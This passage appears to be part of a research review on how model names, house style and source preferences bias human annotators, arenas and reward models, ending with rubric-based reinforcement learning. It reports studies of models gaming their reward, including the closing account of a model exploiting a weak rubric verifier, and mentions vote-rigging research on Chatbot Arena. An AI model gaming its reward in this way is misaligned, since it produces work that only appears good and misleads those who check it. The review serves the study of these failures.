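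To guard against models that name themselves, the site uses a keyword filter, described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), that removes conversations containing names such as GPT, Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site discards votes in which a model has revealed its identity. The study relied on this rule when collecting data from the site, asking models "Who are you?" so that its own votes wouldn't count. The replies helped identify 64 unreleased models from 10 companies, while another 14 stayed anonymous.

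A keyword filter can't catch cases where voters recognize a model by its style, and software recognizes models easily. A classifier in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) correctly identified the source of most of the responses that researchers collected from three models on the live site.

General chatbots can now often identify which company's model wrote a text, without training examples or a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave five models single stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked which model had written each. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from the other eight. It rarely named the exact version, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts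 by models released in 2026.

Annotators can favor a brand even if they know only which company made the model, so they shouldn't be able to paste responses into a chatbot and ask for the source. The chatbot's guess can also be confidently wrong. Fable 5.2 and two other models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Removing headings and bold type would still leave many of the clues they cited, such as GPT models' hedged claims and missing serial commas, Claude models' spaces around dashes, and Gemini models' strings of adjectives.

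It is unclear whether people can identify which model wrote a response. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists did well above chance at telling a therapist's answers from a language model's, but the two counseling experts did not. None of them had to name the model, and no study seems to have tested arena voters on that task. Regular voters have an unusually good chance to learn it, because the site shows them the models' names after every vote. An arena could measure this skill by asking a random sample of voters to guess the models just before it reveals the names.

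### What HelpSteer3-Preference documents

Even a careful project may publish little about blinding. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large human-labeled dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with 40,476 samples that each contain responses from two different models out of a pool of 17. Three to five people labeled each pair on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, including people with science degrees for science questions and software engineers for code.

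| Level of blinding | What the paper and its annotation guidelines document |
|---|---|
| Names and sides | The guidelines call the answers Response 1 and Response 2 and describe them as coming "from different AI models". Neither they nor the account of how the dataset was built mentions hiding names or randomizing sides. |
| Self-naming | Annotators skip prompts about the assistant's own identity, license or characteristics. The guidelines have no rule for a response that names its model unprompted. |
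| House style | Annotators see the original style and should generally prefer the more readable formatting. |
| The project's hopes | The guidelines favor no generator. The paper doesn't describe any attempt to check what annotators believed. |

The labels "Response 1" and "Response 2" suggest that annotators didn't see model names. The average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so annotators favored neither position overall. That is expected if the order was randomized, but it doesn't show whether annotators recognized the models.

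High agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are unbiased, because annotators who share a bias also agree with each other. The project also kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed by more than two points. This filtering raised the reported agreement, which was 0.89 (1 is perfect). If three annotators each independently pick model A's answer over an equally good one 57% of the time, A wins the majority vote 60% of the time. Adding annotators therefore reduces random errors but strengthens a shared preference.

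Two of the written rules could make the labels depend on a model's usual style. Annotators were told to slightly prefer the shorter response when two were tied, which favors the model that writes more briefly. They also had to watch for unwarranted changes of style from earlier turns. Models from the same pool wrote those turns, so a response might look more consistent just because the same model had written the previous turn.

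The vendor that manages the annotators may also matter. Labels from Scale AI clustered around "better", while those from Translated, which handled the other languages, clustered around a tie. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. If training can change how strongly annotators state their preferences, it could presumably also change which habits they reward.

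### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

Many preferences are so weak that a model's name or familiar style can change them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps.

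The explanations make that figure less alarming. In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen, so they probably remembered their choice and paid little attention to the page. In only 21% did the reasons clearly come from the swapped response, and in another 35.5% they were too vague to classify. Language models did most of this sorting. The experiment shows that a written reason is poor evidence that an annotator holds a firm preference. It doesn't show that 91% of ordinary labels are unreliable, because a normal project records the vote before anything could swap it.

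Wu cites other research that found simple changes in wording or display can shift annotators' preferences. *Label Effects* (2026) reports, based on eye-tracking, that people rely heavily on source labels when judging trustworthiness, and warns that preference training could pass this reliance on to models.

Wu then trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels at random. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped. Accuracy on the original test labels hardly showed the damage, falling by 0.9 points and 4.5 points. (The paper also sets the 0.16 beside a figure of 0.39 at 50% swapped, but the second number is a rank correlation, so the two aren't comparable.)

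Random swaps make length a worse guide to the labels. If the longer response wins 60% of pairs, swapping 30% of the labels lowers that to 54%. Noise more likely increases reliance on length because quality is harder to learn, so noise hides the quality signal first and leaves the model with whatever preference for length it already had. If so, noisy labels should also increase reliance on house style, though Wu didn't test this.

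If style blinding makes text so hard to read that annotators make more mistakes, the noisier labels could push the reward model toward the cues that the blinding was meant to keep out.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. For the smaller of Wu's two reward models, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins changed 40% of the model's rankings, compared with 23% for the pairs with the widest margins. Visible brand names would probably distort labels mostly on those same close pairs.

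### When style is what users want

The main objection to hiding style is that people want good style, and annotators who see only plain text can't reward it. The objection doesn't apply to hiding model names, since a model's name doesn't make its answer more useful.

Arenas mostly leave the style visible and adjust the results. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that researchers added length and formatting to LMArena's ranking model to estimate how a model would rank if its answers were like other models' in these respects. This adjusts the ranking but doesn't correct the labels on individual pairs. The study uses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from a French arena to separate two patterns that the adjustment can confuse. Well-formatted answers may win because the models that format well are also better, or because voters favor the better-formatted answers from any given model. Only the second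 pattern is good evidence that voters want the formatting.

Developers can instead collect separate ratings of style. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators score responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Under the guidelines, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the preference, yet 31% of the written reasons contain words about length or detail. Annotators may have used some of those words, such as "detailed", to praise a complete answer, so this doesn't prove that they broke the rule. But it shows how hard it is for one person to keep the scores separate. In the poetry data that *Beauty Is Human* reanalyzes, readers rated each poem on 14 qualities, and the ratings were so closely related that the paper treats them as measures of one general opinion.

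Using different people and different texts should work better. One group could judge content from common-style rewrites, while another compares two layouts of the same answer. For the egg question, the second group would see the correct 11 minutes both as numbered steps and as a paragraph. One rewriter would produce both versions, so neither the facts nor the generator could explain the choice. The developer can then train a separate score for each and combine them:

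$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{content}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{style}}(x,y)$$

Setting the weight $\lambda$ requires an explicit decision about how much style should count. If it is too high, a well-formatted answer with the wrong boiling time can still outscore a correct one. The style score should depend on the prompt, because people who want numbered steps in a recipe may not want them in a condolence letter. The content score needs the precautions described earlier for reward models trained on rewritten text, because it will have to score ordinary answers.

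Some writing habits matter for both scores. Hedging helped Desai and colleagues' detectors recognize GPT models, but readers also use it to judge how far to trust a claim. If the rewriter removes "probably" from an uncertain answer, the annotators who judge content will judge a different claim.

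## Traces of source preference in finished reward models

Developers can test whether a finished reward model favors text from particular generators, even if they had no control over how its training data was labeled or cleaned. These tests show which preferences remain after training, but not which data choice caused them, because published reward models usually differ in starting model, preference pairs and training settings all at once.

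### Correlating reward with likelihood

Besides its tests of length bias, *One Bias After Another* measures whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that is typical of a particular language model. The researchers first calculate how likely a response is under that model, then subtract how likely it is under a panel of other models:

$$s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(x,y) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(x,y)$$

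Here $P_m(y \mid x)$ is the probability that language model $m$ assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. Dividing by the response's length in bytes makes models comparable even though they split text into tokens differently. The median is over the other models in the panel. If a 500-byte response has a log probability of −300 under model $m$, then $s_m$ is −0.60. If the panel's median is −0.62, $\Delta s_m$ is 0.02. Over 500 bytes, that difference makes the response about 22,000 times as likely under $m$ as under a model at the median.

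The final step is to correlate $\Delta s_m$ with the reward, using ranks instead of raw values. A positive correlation means that responses more typical of $m$ tend to get higher rewards.

The researchers took 2,400 prompts from real chats, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The 4,800 responses came from 24 generators. Ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families supplied the likelihoods, and five reward models supplied the scores. The table gives the correlations for seven of the ten language models.

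| Language model | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
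| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Average size, all ten | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The average absolute correlation is about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Every reward model has at least one correlation with a magnitude between 0.2 and 0.4, and the largest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of that variation.

A preference for the reward model's own base, the language model it started from, doesn't fully explain these correlations. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B has the highest correlation for all five reward models, including the two built on Llama. Skywork-Qwen-8B started from Qwen3-8B, but its correlation with text typical of that model is only 0.06.

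Training seems to matter more than the base model. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B have different base models but share a training pipeline, and their correlations across the ten language models follow almost the same pattern (0.92, where 1 is identical in shape). The patterns agree less well (0.54) for Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B, which share a base model but were trained with different pipelines. With only ten language models and a few reward models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

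### Why likelihood is not just style

A language model also assigns more probability to statements it has learned are true. If it has learned how long to boil an egg, it will assign "11 minutes" a higher probability than "4 minutes", whatever the style of the answer. Subtracting the panel's median removes the effect of facts that most of the models have learned, but not of facts that only the better ones have learned. A reward model that scores answers only on accuracy could therefore correlate positively with a strong language model and negatively with a weak one.

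The Qwen2.5 results fit this explanation, since the 7-billion-parameter model has the highest correlations and the 0.5-billion-parameter model has negative ones. But ability can't explain everything, because Gemma-2-9B is fairly capable and its correlations are mostly negative.

Pooling all the prompts also lets differences in topic produce a correlation. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to most answers about mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns higher probability to mathematical text than the panel does. The correlation would then be positive even if the reward model never favored Qwen's style when comparing two answers to the same question. *One Bias After Another* makes this criticism of length corrections that rely on pooled correlations. Correlating the difference in reward within each pair with the difference in $\Delta s_m$ would avoid the problem, and the existing data would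 allow it.

The researchers varied the measure in several ways, including normalizing per token and removing Qwen2.5-7B from the panel, and still found significant correlations. None of these variations separates style from content. The researchers acknowledge that the signal is "entangled with content" and argue that this is why removing one direction from the reward model's representation can't correct it.

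The paper's own check supports that argument only weakly. A linear classifier could partly separate the style classes from the reward models' representations, with scores from 0.66 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one direction lowered the score to about 0.53 or 0.54 for four of the five reward models, as one would expect of a simple bias.

### Reward models and their base model's text

A more direct audit uses responses whose source models are known. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected responses to 977 chat prompts from eight language models and scored them with reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen. Reward models use different scales, so they ranked the eight responses to each prompt by score and averaged each source model's ranks.

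They then compared how different groups of reward models ranked the same text. Each group ranked text from its own base model or family higher than the other groups did. If Qwen's answers were simply better, reward models built on Llama should have ranked them as highly as those built on Qwen did, so answer quality alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers call the preference slight but statistically significant. It remained when they separated the reward models by training data, so differences between the preference datasets can't fully explain it either.

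Reward models also ranked Tülu's text higher when they were trained on Tülu's preference pairs, some of which contain Tülu's own responses, than when they were trained on Skywork's pairs. The reward models may have learned a source preference from the pairs. But one of the Tülu models was itself trained on the same preferences, so its answers may have had the qualities those pairs reward.

This comparison cancels differences in quality only if all the reward models judge quality equally well. A reward model built on Qwen may have learned the same factual claims as Qwen, including false ones, and may score Qwen's answers higher because they match those claims. Mahbub and Feng found signs of such overlap in language models that judged their own answers. If overlap causes the preference here, hiding Qwen's style would not remove it.

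The two audits' findings also differ on how much the base matters. But the audits measure different things, since a response can be typical of Qwen without Qwen having written it, and only Malik and colleagues compared responses within each prompt.

### Matching the reward model to the model it trains

A reward model's preference for text from its own base model could affect reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. The table leaves out three reward models that scored very poorly to begin with. Best-of-16 is the average score when the reward model picks one of 16 answers written by Tülu, and it uses a different set of benchmarks from the last column.

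| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models ranked answers best but trained Tülu worst. Different preference data can't explain this, because when the reward models were trained on Tülu's preference data alone, Tülu scored 56.4 with the Llama-based one and at least 59.5 with the Tülu-based ones. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of using the published reward model for reinforcement learning.

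*One Bias After Another* suggests that sensitivity to model style could partly explain the advantage of matching. In the linear example, a source bonus that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses reinforcement learning reinforces. A Tülu-based reward model may give the same bonus to nearly everything Tülu writes. A Llama-based one would give a larger bonus to answers that resemble Llama's, so training would reward imitation as well as quality.

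The best-of-16 results are compatible with this explanation. The Llama-based reward models ranked Tülu's original answers well, so the problem must have started as training changed those answers. But any other reward-model flaw that a language model can exploit would produce the same pattern, and nobody measured whether Tülu's answers became more like Llama's. Malik and colleagues trained only Tülu. Training Llama with the same reward models would show whether the mismatch with Tülu matters or whether the Llama-based reward models give poor results with any model.

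Matching may also have a drawback. *One Bias After Another* warns that a language model trained with a reward model from its own base may get inflated rewards regardless of quality. A uniform bonus would do no harm, but an extra reward for the most typical answers would strengthen the language model's existing tendencies.

### Preferences that predate the pairs

If part of a reward model's source preference comes from its base model, cleaning the preference pairs can't remove all of it. Pairs that no longer differ in source or style don't directly change that preference, whereas pairs that mix responses from different models and are labeled on quality can reduce it.

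The evidence that reward models inherit source preferences from the models they are built on is indirect. Malik and colleagues' comparison by training data makes it likely that the starting model contributes something, but not necessarily through its pretraining. Tülu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training, so the tendency of Tülu-based reward models to rank Tülu's text higher than Llama-based ones do must have arisen after pretraining. For Qwen, which was pretrained separately, either stage could be responsible.

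Christian and colleagues traced a reward-model bias back to pretraining, though the bias concerned values rather than source models. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in how much probability they gave to words about achievement and relationships, in the same direction as the reward models built on them. The researchers also tested published Llama- and Gemma-based reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences and still found a large gap. The developers of those models had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the bias.

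Researchers could measure how much of a reward model's source preference comes from its base model with a small experiment. They would train reward models from two bases, each once on mixed-generator pairs and once on same-generator pairs, then have all four rank the same responses. If the rankings still differed between bases after training on same-generator pairs, that difference could not have come from learning which source usually wins. Comparing the two reward models trained from each base would show what the choice of pairs had added.

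### AI screeners and job applications

Chat models used as judges also have source preferences, and an experiment on hiring shows which features of the text are associated with them. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of 10 jobs, 5,500 letters in total. Nine of these models, none of them a trained reward model, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone or both. With four repeats, this came to 414,000 evaluations.

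For each candidate, the researchers compared an evaluator's score for one writer's letter with that evaluator's average across all writers. When evaluators saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above average and Llama-3.1-8B's scored 0.53 points below. When evaluators could also see the CV, the most favored writer's advantage shrank to 0.12 points.

Even small gaps could change who made a shortlist. In the worst case, the stronger half of the candidates used Llama-3.1-8B for their letters and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2. About two more of the 25 stronger candidates then fell out of the top half than when everyone used Llama.

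Pagan and colleagues measured 20 features of the letters. They estimated how much 19 of them affected the scores based on letters alone, leaving out similarity to the CV because the evaluators couldn't see it. Similarity to the job advertisement had the largest effect, nearly three times that of readability, the second largest. All nine evaluators also gave higher scores to longer letters and longer words, and lower scores to letters with many paragraphs or a neutral tone. GPT-4o-mini's letters followed the advertisement most closely, and on letters alone they scored almost as high as Gemini's.

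The study held the quality of the candidate constant, but not the quality of the letter. A letter that addresses the job's requirements may be a better letter, so this feature, the most important of the "style" features, partly measures content. Developers who match the two responses in a preference pair on this feature could remove some of the difference in quality between them.

The researchers conclude that little of the preference depends on an unmeasured "fingerprint" of the writer. For letters alone, the job, the candidate and the evaluator explained 66.9% of the variation in scores. Adding the writer's identity raised this to 69.5%, while adding the text features instead raised it to 70.6%. But the features also vary among letters by the same writer, so they could explain more variation overall and still miss some of what the writer's identity explains. Adding the writer's identity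 to a model that already includes the features would test this.

### Self-preference and shared taste

Some evaluators in the hiring study favored their own letters. With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports wider variation among 20 models, of which 8 favored their own output, 9 favored other models' output, and 3 were close to neutral.

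Different models may prefer the same kind of text, rather than each preferring its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models wrote descriptions of products, papers and films, then chose between these and human-written ones. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77–95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. After accounting for the appeal of each writer's text and each judge's general preference for AI text, the models favored their own text by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment could reliably detect a self-preference of 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one remains possible.

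A shared preference would also fit the finding that all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. An audit that only tests whether a reward model favors its own base model would miss this preference, because it would persist even if the base changed.

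## Responses stronger than any in the training pairs

A reward model trained on one generator's answers will usually have to score better answers later. Reinforcement learning aims to make a language model give better answers than it gave at the start, and developers also use reward models to choose among answers from stronger models. Same-generator pairs contain no such answers, so training provides no feedback on how the reward model scores them.

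### Two ways to misjudge an excellent answer

Suppose the training pairs for the boiled-egg question came from a model whose best answers give only the correct time, 11 minutes. A stronger model then writes two better answers. Both give that time and say to cool the egg in cold water, and one also explains how to adjust the time for a large egg.

The reward model may be unable to rank these two answers because it never learned that the adjustment is useful. Reinforcement learning then does not favor the more complete answer, and improvement stops there. The reward model may instead score both below the plain correct answer because their style is unfamiliar. This is worse because training then moves the language model away from the best answers.

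A reward model can fail to rank responses stronger than any in its training pairs, even when every label is right. Under Pukdee and colleagues' formula for best-of-$N$ pairs, all answers better than everything the generator wrote get the same score, so the model can't tell which of them is best. Lower scores for unfamiliar text have a different cause, a preference for certain sources, which training on same-generator pairs doesn't change.

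A developer therefore needs two tests. The first uses pairs of excellent answers from one new generator to check whether the reward model can rank them. The second pairs an excellent answer from a new generator with a merely good one from the training generator to check whether the reward model penalizes unfamiliar text.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that a reward model can separate good answers from bad ones well and still give different scores to equally good ones. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare each answer's reward with the batch average, so these differences also affect training.

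### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how ranking errors affect reinforcement learning. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the true quality $r^*$ of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an answer's quality is the share of those answers that it beats. The reward model gives the answer a reward $r = f(r^*)$, where $f$ can put answers in the wrong order but keeps the rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. If training reaches the exact optimum of the penalized problem behind DPO, the trained model's expected quality is

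$$Q(\beta) = \int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $u$ is a reward, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the answer that receives it, and $w(u)$ is that answer's weight after training. The denominator makes the weights average 1, and $\beta$ sets the drift penalty, as in DPO. The exponential makes high rewards dominate. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a reward of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of 0.9, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it counts about 22,000 times as much. The theorem also shows that drift depends only on $\beta$, so the formula compares reward models at equal drift.

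The table gives the expected quality when the reward model ranks some answers in reverse order. When it reverses the order of the best 10%, the best answer gets a reward of 0.9 and the answer at the 90th percentile gets 1.

| Answers ranked in reverse | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best 10% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Worst 90% | 0.64 | 0.99 |

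Reversing the order of the best 10% of responses lowers expected quality slightly under a strong penalty and much more under a weak one. With a weak penalty, a reward model that ranks only the best 10% correctly works as well as a perfect one. The reversed case also shows over-optimization. As $\beta$ falls from 0.1, expected quality rises to about 0.925 near $\beta = 0.04$ and then drops to 0.91, while the average reward rises throughout, from 0.90 to 0.99.

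Because $f$ depends only on quality, the theorem assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards, which rules out a source preference. To include one, we can replace $f^{-1}(u)$ with the average quality of all answers that receive the reward $u$. Suppose half of the best 10% of answers are in an unfamiliar style and the reward model ranks them last. At $\beta = 0.01$, expected quality is still 0.98, because training finds the other half. If all of the best 10% are in that style, expected quality falls to 0.89. Marking down unfamiliar text should therefore lower quality most when nearly all the best answers are in an unfamiliar style.

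The theorem concerns the starting model's rare best answers. At $\beta = 0.01$, training makes any of them at most about 100 times as likely, so an answer that the model would write once in a billion attempts would still appear at most about once in ten million. Applying the theorem to better answers requires treating the improved model as a new starting point and measuring how well the reward model ranks the improved model's best answers. Answers from a stronger outside model need their own measurement, because the theorem does not imply that a reward model accurate on one model's best answers will be accurate on another's.

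### Accuracy on answers from stronger generators

No published study seems to have measured how accurately trained reward models rank pairs of responses from increasingly strong generators. The closest test is *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which prompted language models to check solutions to problems with known answers. Fifteen models each wrote solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each checked the solutions from all fifteen.

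The checkers accepted most correct solutions, and slightly more of them when the generator was strong, but they missed far more of the strong generators' mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics solutions and only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Even if it had accepted every correct solution, its average accuracy on right and wrong solutions would have been 84% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 59% for Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so differences in problem difficulty don't explain the gap.

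Weak models often contradict themselves, so their mistakes are easier to spot than those of strong models, which tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If reward models also rely on surface signs such as contradictions, reinforcement learning will gradually leave a language model with the mistakes its reward model doesn't detect. However, a trained reward model that gives a score may behave differently from a prompted checker that judges answers right or wrong.

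Tests of trained reward models have covered unfamiliar styles but have not varied the generator's strength. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had seven leading models write answers in four distinct styles to each of 1,097 prompts, then rewrote the prompts so that each called for a particular style. The best of 24 reward models picked the fitting answer 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In two-way comparisons, a separate reward model built on Tülu was right 63% of the time, and a DPO model with the same backbone was right 55% of the time. These scores show that reward models are poor at matching competent answers to a request, but they do not show that reward models penalize stronger models' answers.

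*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes cases in which some reward models failed to recognize high quality in literary or specialized technical writing. These cases came from a search for answers on which reward models disagree, so they don't show how common the problem is.

A high benchmark score also doesn't show that a reward model can judge responses stronger than those it was trained on. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and success at picking the best of 16 answers, but an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model wrote all of those answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that language models became significantly worse when trained on preference labels from a reward model that had outscored the paper's own judge on the same benchmark.

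### Training a reward model on a stronger model's pairs

The obvious way to include better answers in the training pairs is to sample them from a better model. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tried this on 5,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they would later train, or two from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair. They trained reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs, then used them for reinforcement learning.

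The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, the finished chat version of the same model. HealthBench grades medical answers against criteria written by experts.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own answers | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

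Gemini's pairs gave the worst results on both measures. Adding them to Qwen's own pairs raised the win rate but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model learned superficial features from Gemini's pairs, ones that a language-model judge rates highly.

Authorship can't have been one of those features, because one model wrote both answers in every pair. A simpler explanation is that poor coverage hurts whether the new answers are stronger or weaker than those in the training pairs. A reward model trained only on Gemini's answers must start by ranking Qwen's much weaker ones, which contain faults that are rare in Gemini's.

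The higher win rate with both kinds of pair could also come from having twice as much data, since the researchers did not test 10,000 of Qwen's own pairs. They note that other teams have trained good reward models on outside models' answers, but used far more data, up to 20 million samples.

### Turning strong answers into written criteria

Zhang and colleagues had more success when they used strong answers to write rubrics. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A second language model, called the verifier, checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

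$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i V_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$V_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight.

GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone, then read two answers and revised the rubric to tell them apart. In the repeated version, each round used the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. In one example, two Gemini answers about a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added, among other things, a criterion for recommending urgent imaging, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

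The table shows results after reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" answers came from 16 leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. All columns except the last show win rates against Qwen3-8B.

| Answers used to revise the rubric | General prompts | Arena prompts | Medicine | Finance | HealthBench |
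|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.3004 |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.2912 |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.3163 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.3348 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.3513 |

Great pairs scored higher than good ones in every column. Diversity added less: it improved all five columns, but only the 3-point gain in medicine is clearly larger than the others. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which would inflate them for every rubric in the table, but HealthBench doesn't have that problem. The best rubrics also beat supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in all four sets of prompts.

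The rubrics were much less accurate on better answers. Those written from the prompt alone agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66% of pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base but only 40% of pairs from Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as errors, so part of that drop probably comes from pairs in which both answers met the same criteria. On the Qwen3-8B pairs, rubrics written with four great pairs reached 49% agreement, and those written with diverse answers reached 48%, so greater accuracy on strong answers can't be the whole reason the diverse answers helped.

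A rubric can draw on strong answers without copying their style because the reward is based only on the rubric's criteria. Gemini may use bold headings in both of its answers about the blood clot, but a criterion about urgent imaging gives no credit for bold type. Style can still affect the reward, however, because about 2% of the revisions to the medical rubrics required a particular structure or format. Another 17% required explicit statements or justifications, which could favor models that habitually spell everything out. The verifier's scores may also depend on style.

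The comparison with the appendix experiment is also uneven because GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini applied them, while the ordinary reward models had only 8 billion parameters. Some of the rubrics' advantage may come from the stronger GPT models rather than from the written criteria themselves.

Reading actual answers seems important when writing a rubric. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 50.6%. In a sample of the failures, the most common faults were missing criteria (34%) and misaligned or overly rigid criteria (24%). Even a rubric revised using strong answers gives no credit for a good point that none of those answers made.

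### How a language model games a rubric

Models trained with reinforcement learning exploit rubrics too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit and measured how many of these credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

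With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes. If a criterion requires both a boiling time and an explanation of how to cool the egg, a verifier may credit an answer that gives only the time. It may also credit a claim that the answer only implies, or accept any remark on the right subject.

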